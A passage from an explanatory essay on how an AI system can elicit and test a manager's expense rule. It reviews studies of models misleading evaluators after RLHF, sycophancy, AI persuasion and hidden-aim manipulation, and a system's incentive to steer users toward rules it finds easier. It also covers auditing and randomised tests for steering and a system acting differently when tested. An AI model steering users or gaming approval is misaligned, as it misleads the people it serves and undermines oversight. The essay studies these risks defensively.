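After the odd answer, R1 and R2 are equally likely, because each needs one mistake to explain it. Suppose there was also a 10% chance from the start that her rule wasn't on the shortlist, and that a missing rule is equally likely to give any of the four pairs of verdicts. When she flags B but not A, the chance that her rule is missing rises to 30%. If she does the same with a second pair, it rises to 77%. The system should then ask what bothers her about B and look for new rules, instead of adopting the candidate that fits least badly.

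### Choosing code through tests

Software researchers have built systems that work this way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, and another removes both 2s and returns 1, 3, 4. The user could have meant either, and one question about this list would show which.

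Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a system that asks such questions. A language model writes several programs and several tests, each test with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program, counts how many programs pass and how many fail each test, and scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. A test that splits four programs evenly scores 1, and a test that all of them pass scores 0. The user sees the highest-scoring test and says whether the output is right, and TiCoder discards the programs inconsistent with that answer.

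In the user study, 15 programmers from industry and universities each did three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. Each task had five programs, one of which was correct. Without tests, participants gave the right final answer 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, their final answer was right 84% of the time, a highly significant improvement. When they had to supply the tests' outputs themselves, the figure was 64%, which was not significantly different from 40%. Participants reported less mental effort with both kinds of test, and the tests did not significantly change how long the tasks took.

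Part of the gain may come from having fewer programs to read. Answering the tests correctly left people with three or four programs instead of five, which would raise the chance of picking correctly at random from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the tests also gave people something concrete to reason about.

In one task, seeing a proposed answer made a large difference. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a proposed output of 3. In another task, the proposed outputs were wrong and everybody rejected them, so participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. The manager's system can avoid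 the problem, because a claim has only two possible verdicts and the screen can offer both.

TiCoder cannot recover from a user's mistake. If the user misjudges one test, it discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip a test. The expense system could also lower a rule's probability after an answer that contradicts it, as in the calculation above, instead of deleting the rule.

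A few questions can help a lot when the answers are reliable. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a user who always answered correctly on 427 short programming problems. The first program GPT-4-turbo suggested was correct 70% of the time without questions, 81% after one and 83% after five. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of problems and 1.5 on another to find a test that matched what the user wanted. These results are the best case, because real users make mistakes.

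Testing can also reveal faults that experts miss when they read a rule. Lahiri reports a case in which GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check exposed the fault by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them. A similar check for an expense rule would take claims the manager has judged, reverse her verdicts and check whether the rule disagrees with them.

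### Reading programs or answering questions about cases

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches. Participants highlighted a few pieces of text in a document, such as bank addresses, and the system learned a program to extract the rest. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit a handful of examples. In one version of the interface, participants could read the leading program in English and replace parts of it with alternatives. In another, the system ran the leading program and other candidates on the document, found a place where their results differed, and asked participants what it should highlight there. A basic version had neither feature.

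The 29 people who finished the study did three tasks, each with a different interface. They made significantly fewer errors with the clarifying questions than with the basic interface (p = .01). They also made fewer errors with the readable programs, but that reduction was not quite significant (p = .06). The two features did not differ significantly from each other, and neither affected how long people took.

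The questions and the program reader differed most clearly in how many people used them. When the questions were available, 93% of participants answered them, but only 45% used the program reader when they had it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that correcting a program looked like more work than adding another example. They think the program reader may have reduced errors simply because people spent longer looking at the screen.

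A later paper, *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017), reports that the questions "vastly outperformed the other interaction models" in speed and users' confidence. The original results don't support such a strong claim. Completion times were similar, and the difference in confidence was not quite significant (p = .07). More than 50 other people started the study but gave up, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

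Judging cases isn't always easier than reading about behaviour. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Socrates, which asks multiple-choice questions about what a program should do in a described situation. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. Her first example also fits a program that leaves smiling people's faces clear, or one that leaves blonde people's faces clear. Socrates asks her to imagine a photograph of herself and two others who share some of these features, and to choose which faces should stay clear.

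Eighteen computer science students answered both kinds of question. They got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 64.1% when they had to work out the correct output for a particular input. But the cases were demanding, because participants had to type out whole tables for some tasks and find every relevant object in photographs for others. Choosing between "flag" and "pass" is much simpler, so the manager would probably lose less accuracy by judging cases.

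The expense system could combine the two methods. It could describe two $800 claims with receipts, one from a weekend and one from a weekday, and offer four answers: flag both, flag neither, flag only the weekend claim, or none of these. This puts cases A and B into a single question, and the last option allows for the possibility that the right rule is missing. The wording of the options could still introduce errors. Socrates uses GPT-4o to translate logical formulas into English, and Barnaby and colleagues acknowledge that a mistranslation could lead a user to the wrong answer, although they consider the risk negligible.

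### Seeing what a program does

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested live programming as a different way of making behaviour visible. Live programming displays the values in a program as it runs and updates them after every edit. The study used AI tools that are now several generations old, but participants faced a choice much like the manager's.

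Seventeen programmers did two tasks, each with a fixed set of five AI suggestions and a limit of ten minutes. Eight had live values, while the other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. In the other task, which involved statistics about dogs, two of the five were correct.

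Five people, all working without live values, failed to validate the suggestions, one of them on both tasks. Three accepted a wrong program for the letter task, and three ran out of time on the dog task before they had finished checking. Ferdowsi and colleagues count running out of time as underreliance, although these participants hadn't rejected a correct program.

On each task, three of nine people failed without live values and none of eight failed with them. This difference was not significant, since a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if live values made no difference (p = .206). The result fits the view that people check more when checking takes little effort, but 17 people are too few to establish it.

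The three people who accepted a wrong program had received a separating case, because their text contained two equally common letter pairs. One of them never ran the code. The other two ran only one suggestion, so they didn't see that other suggestions gave different results. One of those two said that reading the comments had been a key factor in the choice. The chosen program began with a comment saying that it settled ties alphabetically, but the code didn't do this.

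This participant relied partly on presentation, but the case is a single anecdote, and nobody designed the comment to test persuasion. Ten of the 17 participants also said they preferred suggestions that were short or readable, qualities unrelated to correctness.

Five of the eight people who could see live values inside the program noticed the tie by looking at them. The expense system could similarly show which condition led to each verdict, such as "flagged because the amount is over $500". A manager who agreed with the verdict for a different reason would then see the mismatch. The system should show the reason only after she has given her own verdict, because showing it earlier would reveal which rule was being applied.

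### Ideas before and after testing

A much larger study in another field found that AI proposals looked better than they turned out to be. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas for research on language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent about 100 hours on each project. Afterwards, reviewers who didn't know where each idea came from rated it from 1 to 10. Different reviewers had rated the same ideas before anyone tried them.

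| Average rating | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness, after | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall, before | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall, after | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures that both sets of reviewers used. The AI ideas ended up rated below the human ones, but that difference wasn't significant when each idea was counted once. Ratings before and after were mostly weakly related, so the first ratings were a poor guide to which ideas would work.

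This evidence is an analogy, because a research idea is a plan and not a rule for classifying cases. The experiment also used an AI model from 2024 and didn't test whether good writing caused the high early ratings. But testing a research idea took weeks, whereas an expense system can run R1 on 1,000 past claims almost at once, so the manager has far less reason to rely on first impressions.

### What separating cases can miss

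The manager may be unable to judge an unusual claim. If she has never thought about large weekend claims with receipts, she may make up an answer to case A that she would reverse a week later. The system should let her skip such a claim and should not count the skip as evidence for or against any rule. It should also use real past claims rather than artificial ones when the rules give different results on them.

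The system can also favour a rule by choosing which disagreements to ask about. Suppose the shortlist contains R1, R2 and "over $450", and the system asks only about $470 claims with receipts. If the manager passes them all, she has ruled out "over $450" but learned nothing about whether R1 or R2 is right. Glassman and colleagues warn that people who ask a system to point out its own mistakes are exposed to errors in what it points out. A simple safeguard is to require at least one claim that separates each pair of shortlisted rules that disagree. Case A separates R2 from the other two candidates and case B separates R1 from the other two, so together they cover all three pairs. To avoid the biased sampling described earlier, the system should draw each claim at random from all those that separate the pair.

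Rules can also agree on every tested case and differ later. Barnaby and colleagues measured how often this happens in 157 programming tasks. They compared Socrates with earlier systems that ask about inputs from a fixed set, usually of a few hundred, until the remaining programs agree on the whole set. Even when every answer was correct, the earlier systems ended up with a wrong program in about 15% of the image tasks and 23% of the others, mostly because programs that agreed on the whole set behaved differently on other inputs. Socrates found the right program every time by reasoning about the programs themselves instead of a fixed set of inputs, but the researchers had made sure the right program was always among the candidates.

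The three expense rules are simple enough for a system to compare on all eight kinds of claim. It can't do this for a rule such as "claims that look excessive for the trip", because nobody can list every kind of trip.

Some faults in a rule never show up in its verdicts. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) proves that examples alone can't eliminate certain unwanted operations that users can easily remove by pointing to them in the program. In its user study, participants chose to give feedback on parts of the program rather than examples 66% of the time. An expense rule might look up an employee's medical leave and then ignore it. The manager would never discover this by judging claims, but she would object if she read the rule. She therefore needs to see the rule as well as its verdicts.

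### Held-out cases

Separating cases help the manager choose between the rules on the shortlist, but even the best of those rules may be wrong. To test the rule she chooses, she needs held-out cases, which are claims that played no part in producing or choosing it. The company should set these claims aside at random before the system proposes any rules, and the manager should judge them without seeing the rule's results.

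If a rule is wrong about a share e of all claims, the chance that n random claims reveal no mistake is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A rule that is wrong on 5% of claims has about a 5% chance of making no errors on a random sample of 60. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 claims. R1 disagrees with R2 on 10 of the 1,000 past claims, so if she meant R2, a random sample of 60 would miss the problem 54% of the time.

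She can do better by sampling the rule's flags and passes separately. R1 flags 100 past claims and passes 900, with 5 wrong verdicts in each group. If she checks 30 random claims from each group, her chance of missing all 10 mistakes falls to 14%. Most of the improvement comes from checking the flags, but she should still check some passes in case the rule is too narrow.

A sample with equal numbers of flags and passes has to be reweighted before anyone uses it to estimate how often the rule is wrong. Suppose the manager checks 30 of each and disagrees with 2 of the flags and none of the passes. The rule flags a tenth of all claims, or 100 in every 1,000. If 2/30 of those flags are wrong, the rule makes about 7 mistakes per 1,000 claims, an estimated error rate of 0.7%. Dividing the 2 mistakes by the 60 sampled claims would give 3.3%, which is too high because flags make up half the sample.

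Her own mistakes can also make her disagree with the rule. If she misjudges 5% of claims, she will disagree with a perfect rule on an average of 3 claims in 60, and will agree with it on all 60 only about 5% of the time. A disagreement should therefore lead to a second look before anyone rejects the rule. The system could mix the disputed claim with a few undisputed ones and ask her to judge them all again, so that she can't tell which verdict is in question.

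If the system changes a rule because of mistakes on the held-out claims, it needs to test the revised rule on new claims. Otherwise it can keep trying rules until one passes. If 20 wrong rules each have an independent 5% chance of passing the same test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

A sample of past claims can also become outdated. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 large claims had receipts after the company told staff to attach them. The old sample would not reflect this change, but three claims drawn at random from those 100 would expose R1 about 99% of the time. The company should therefore draw a new sample whenever its policies or its staff's habits change.

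## When the system favours one of the rules

Testing a rule on real claims can show that it is wrong, but not why the manager chose it. The system may have influenced her choice by accident, or its training or a goal may have led it to favour R1 ("over $500") over R2 ("no receipt"). Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI steers people between general rules like these. The evidence comes from studies of opinions, purchases, reading questions and computer programs, so it applies to the manager only by analogy.

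### The argument and its weak points

The argument for expecting deliberate steering has four premises: people's choices depend on how the options are presented, the system controls the presentation, training or a goal gives it a reason to favour a rule, and the manager can't see the influence. If all four hold, she may adopt the rule the system favours and believe the choice was entirely hers.

Presentation matters least to a manager who already knows her rule. Marusich and colleagues also found that extremely persuasive explanations influenced people no more than neutral ones. But many managers have not put a rule into words, and the system needs to sway only some of them. When the law students judged a bail model, their trust in it ranged from 9% to 88% depending on how it was described.

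The company can limit the system's control, for example by imposing a template or having another model write the descriptions. The system usually still decides which rules to list and what counts as a receipt. The company could make those decisions too, but it would then be doing most of the work it wanted the system to do.

An expense system can favour R1 without gaining anything when a manager picks it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The score may depend on which proposals managers accept or on how easily the system can apply the rule they pick.

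Even if the manager doesn't notice the system's influence, she can notice when the rule it favours gives a wrong verdict. If R1 passes a $40 taxi fare that she would have flagged, she knows R1 is wrong, however well the system argued for it. This works if she judges the fare independently of the system's arguments. But a manager who was still forming her rule may have learned from those arguments to be lenient about small claims, and her verdicts will then agree with R1.

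The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, independently of the others, should therefore give about a 41% chance that all four are true. For the same reason, a company can prevent this kind of steering by making any one premise false.

### Accident, approval and goals

The system might favour a rule by accident. For example, it might describe R1 better because its training text contained more about spending limits than about receipts. Such a bias serves no goal, so the system has no reason to bring it back in another form if a developer corrects it.

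Training on human approval can produce a bias that neither the developer nor the system intended, and that is harder to remove. Suppose the system can word R1 in ten ways, and each wording has an independent 10% chance of being accepted. The chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 20 wordings, it is about 88%. A training process that tries many wordings and keeps the ones people accept will therefore tend to find one that gets a wrong rule accepted.

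The same process also finds clear descriptions of correct rules. It can teach the system to propose correct rules more often, but only if the system has outside knowledge or another answer from the manager. Otherwise, the system can win more approval only by presenting its proposals better.

It can also win approval by agreeing with her. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In an extreme case, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

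If a manager mentions "the big ones", the system may therefore recommend R1 warmly. If she questions R2, the system may withdraw it even though R2 is right. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that gives in to please someone looks the same from outside as a model that corrects a real mistake.

A system with a goal that R1 serves better may push R1 even on managers who lean towards R2, whereas a system trained for approval would tend to favour whichever rule a particular manager is likely to accept.

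### Training on approval

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

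Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, and the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after this training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten.

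| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, trained on ratings for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly improved the answers. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's version. The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, since they spent slightly longer on them.

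The programming task is closer to the manager's, because a program is a general rule. It also suggests that checking rules on cases has a weakness. If training rewards a system for passing easy checks, its rules may do well on exactly the claims a busy manager would think to test them on.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The model that predicted the ratings didn't see the passages at all. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

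When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the two reading set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though training no longer reduced it. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything, but the paper hadn't mentioned this.

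The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't disproved the evaluators' errors. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

The flaw in the experiment may make it more relevant to the manager. The model lacked the information to learn which answer was right, but it could still learn to sound right. An expense system that has only her ambiguous examples is in a similar position. It should get more information, for example from her answer about a case that separates the rules, before it is rewarded for having its rule accepted.

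Another possible remedy is to work out what people thought they were approving. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. In simplified form, the two quantities are:

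approval = Σ (how far she thinks the rule has a feature) × (how much she values the feature)

true value = Σ (how far the rule really has the feature) × (how much she values the feature)

Suppose the manager values catching missing receipts at 1 and catching large amounts at 0. The system describes R1 as "claims that deserve a second look", and she takes this to mean claims without receipts. Her approval is 1, but R1 catches large amounts, so its true value is 0. A developer who knew what she believed would reward the system for catching missing receipts, not for proposing R1. The system could find out what she believes by asking her to predict what the rule would do with a $40 taxi fare that has no receipt.

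Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and their method can't always distinguish between values. If the person choosing believes that every rule she is shown catches large amounts and missing receipts equally well, it's impossible to tell from her approvals which of the two she cares about.

### An incentive to influence users

Yudkowsky describes an incentive for an AI to influence any users its goals involve, and this incentive doesn't depend on approval. For example, an AI with the goal of improving itself also has a reason to keep its programmers from interfering. The argument applies even to an AI that faithfully carries out users' instructions, because it is likely to succeed more often if they give it easier ones.

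R1 could be easier for the system to apply than R2. Suppose the system applies R1 correctly to 99% of claims, because it only has to read an amount, but R2 to 90%, because it has to interpret photographs of receipts. Its goal is to apply the chosen rule correctly. If 44% of managers choose R1 and the rest choose R2, its average accuracy is 94.0%. A presentation that persuades 62% to choose R1 raises this to 95.6%, even if most of the managers it persuaded had meant R2.

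This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that any expense system behaves this way. To do so, a system would have to predict how managers respond to wording and treat their choice as something it can influence. Its training would also have to reward this behaviour more than penalise it. Yudkowsky says the incentive exists "by default", which leaves open the possibility that developers can remove it.

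In this example, the developers could score the system relative to the usual accuracy for each rule. Accuracies of 99% on R1 and 90% on R2 would then both score zero, so the system would gain nothing by changing the manager's mind. They would need good estimates of how hard each rule is, including rules that nobody has used before.

### How well AI systems persuade

An incentive to steer people matters more if the system is good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

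The AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped to choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for bonuses. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the same AI, they still moved people 4.1 points less than it did. In another experiment, the AI also raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did. People who had spoken to it gave a share of a £1 bonus that was 14.7 percentage points larger.

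Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI and limited its messages to about the length of the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

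A word limit for the supporting text could therefore reduce the system's influence, but in this experiment the limit reduced it only to the level of an expert debater. The effects on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading helps the manager less, because she chooses her rule on the day she reads the argument, and the system keeps applying the rule after the argument has stopped influencing her.

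Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied a choice more like picking from a shortlist. Their 233 participants each considered three scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had four options in random order, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant was neutral, another had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

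| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches on purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the hidden aim.) The tactics made little difference, so the model needed only an aim and could work out for itself how to pursue it. Some people also moved towards bad options with the neutral assistant, so this can happen without any hidden aim.

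Few participants mentioned suspicions in their written comments. For purchases, 13.2% of participants whose assistant had a hidden aim noted signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant was also given manipulation tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. Participants weren't asked directly about this, so more may have noticed. Most still rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

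Both experiments tested what AI can do when told to persuade, so they don't show how often it would try without instructions. Neither experiment had people choose a general rule. Sabour and colleagues' participants imagined themselves in somebody else's situation, so they had no intention of their own to remember. Both studies also used conversations, which give an AI far more opportunity to persuade than three short descriptions on a screen. The results are most relevant to a manager who discusses the shortlist with the system because she isn't sure what she meant.

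### Whether anyone can recognise manipulation

If the manager can't spot steering herself, another AI might spot it for her. One argument for optimism is that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If the system writes 20 descriptions of R1, predicts which one managers will find most convincing and shows her that one, an equally capable AI auditor can make the same prediction.

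The auditor doesn't see the 19 discarded descriptions, so it can't tell whether a convincing description of R1 is the best of 20 attempts, an ordinary first attempt or a fair account of a good rule. It can partly check this by writing 19 descriptions itself and ranking the system's among them. The system's description would come top in about 1 in 20 shortlists if the system always showed its first attempt, and in about half (20 / 39) if it always showed the best of 20. That difference would be clear after 20 shortlists, though not after one.

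These figures assume that the auditor writes similar descriptions and predicts people's reactions accurately. A weaker auditor might miss the pattern, and if the auditor is a copy of the system, it might favour the same rule. The auditor also has to exclude descriptions that are convincing for a good reason, such as a true statement that the finance department requires receipts.

Examining a model's internal activity may not reliably reveal misleading output either. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for patterns in this activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. The method may therefore miss misleading behaviour that training has produced unintentionally.

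There is also a dispute about whether manipulation has a precise definition that an AI could follow. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that it does. People tend to call influence manipulation when the resulting action seems to come from somebody else's will instead of the person's own. Byrnes thinks this depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which people's desires have no earlier causes. The better an AI can predict what shapes a person's desires, the less that picture will constrain it. People also tend to call the same influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

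Byrnes considers several replacements. One is to compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing, but true information also changes what people want. If the system tells the manager that 95% of large claims lack receipts, she may realise that the missing receipts were what bothered her, which is the kind of help she needs. Another is to compare a person's conclusion with the one she would reach after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth exploring but doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.

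A third proposal is that the AI should give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes replies that an AI can't explain something difficult unless it cares whether the person understands it, and that changing beliefs often changes desires. A commenter on the essay is more hopeful, arguing that an intelligent system has to split large problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them must not overwrite one another's goals. The commenter takes this as a sign that some natural form of non-manipulation exists, but admits that the argument doesn't show what it is.

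The expense example avoids part of the problem. The company can measure steering as a change in which rule managers choose, without deciding whether the influence was wrong. It can also reward the system when managers correctly predict how each rule would treat a claim, regardless of which rule they pick. That would give the system an incentive to improve their understanding but not to influence their choice. Byrnes's doubt still applies to a manager who has no rule yet, because the explanation that helps her understand the options may also shape what she decides she meant.

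### A randomised test for steering

A company can test for steering without examining the system's internal workings or defining manipulation. It prepares two presentations of the same shortlist and randomly assigns each manager to see one. Random assignment should make the two groups similar, so a large enough difference in their choices can be attributed to the presentation.

Suppose 100 people see each version. R1 is chosen by 62% of those who see the system's own descriptions and by 44% of those who see the same rules in a plain template. The effect is 18 percentage points. Its standard error is

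√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 100) = 0.069

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 4 to 32 points. The company can be fairly confident that the presentation affects the choice, but the effect could be slight or very large.

The test doesn't show which group chose better, but the company can find out by giving participants a written rule to teach. When everyone is told to teach R2, each choice of R1 is a mistake, and the system's descriptions have caused about 18 extra mistakes per 100 people. But these participants know their rule, so this version of the test may underestimate the effect on managers who are still working theirs out.

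A null result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. If 50% choose R1 under one version and 48% under the other, the interval for the difference runs from about −12 to 16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, the company would need nearly 1,600 people per version. Few companies have that many managers, but the developer could pool results from many customers.

A system can also steer every manager without changing the overall share who choose each rule. For example, an approval-trained system might push managers who mention amounts towards R1 and managers who mention paperwork towards R2, and the two effects could cancel out. The company should therefore record what managers say before they see the shortlist and compare the two versions within each group.

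The test detects effects of presentation but not omissions from the shortlist. If R2 is missing from both versions, managers might choose R1 equally often in each, and the system would pass. Testing for omissions requires people whose rules are already known and a count of how often their rule appears on the list.

Finally, a system that behaves differently outside tests could pass them and still steer managers in ordinary use. Running the comparison during normal work makes the results more representative but can't rule this out. Developers should also avoid training the system directly on the test results, because it might learn to do well on the test without becoming fairer elsewhere.

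### Safeguards for different kinds of system

Which safeguards work depends on the kind of system. An honest but biased system favours a rule by accident and cooperates when someone corrects it. An approval-tuned system does whatever has won acceptance before. A strategic system pursues a goal and may work around a safeguard that gets in its way.

| Safeguard | Honest but biased | Tuned for approval | Strategic |
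|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the system to be fair | May help | Unreliable, if persuasion earns more reward | Assumes the cooperation that is in doubt |
| Template or blind rewriting | Removes most unequal wording | Leaves less to tune | Doesn't stop it leaving out a rule |
| Debate between separate advisers | Can reveal omissions | Both advisers may aim to please | Fails if the advisers share a goal |
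| Rewarding right verdicts instead of acceptance | Hardly affects the bias | Removes the main cause | May leave the goal in place |
| Separating cases chosen by other software | Exposes a wrong rule | Exposes a wrong rule | Exposes a wrong rule if the system then applies the rule it showed |
| Randomised test | Measures the bias | Measures it if the groups are analysed separately | May miss it |

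Changing the reward has some experimental support. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But if the expense company based this reward on random claims, R1 would still earn 99% of the reward that R2 earns, because the two rules agree on 990 of the 1,000 past claims. The company should give extra weight to claims on which the rules disagree, and the manager should judge those claims without seeing the system's arguments.

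Against a strategic system, the company needs safeguards that work even if the system is uncooperative or dishonest about its aims. Ordinary software can draw the claims at random, hide which rule gives which verdict and run the exact rule that the manager approved. Somebody other than the system must control that software and check that the shortlist hasn't left out obvious rules.

A company that treats an honest system as strategic also loses useful advice. In the earlier example about the order of the list, 80 of 100 managers chose correctly with the system's ranking and 71 with a random order. If a steering system always put the wrong rule first, only 56 would choose correctly. Random order therefore loses 9 correct choices with the honest system and gains 15 with the steering one. If adopting a wrong rule does the same harm in both cases, random order is better only when the chance that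 the system is steering is above 37.5% (9 / 24).
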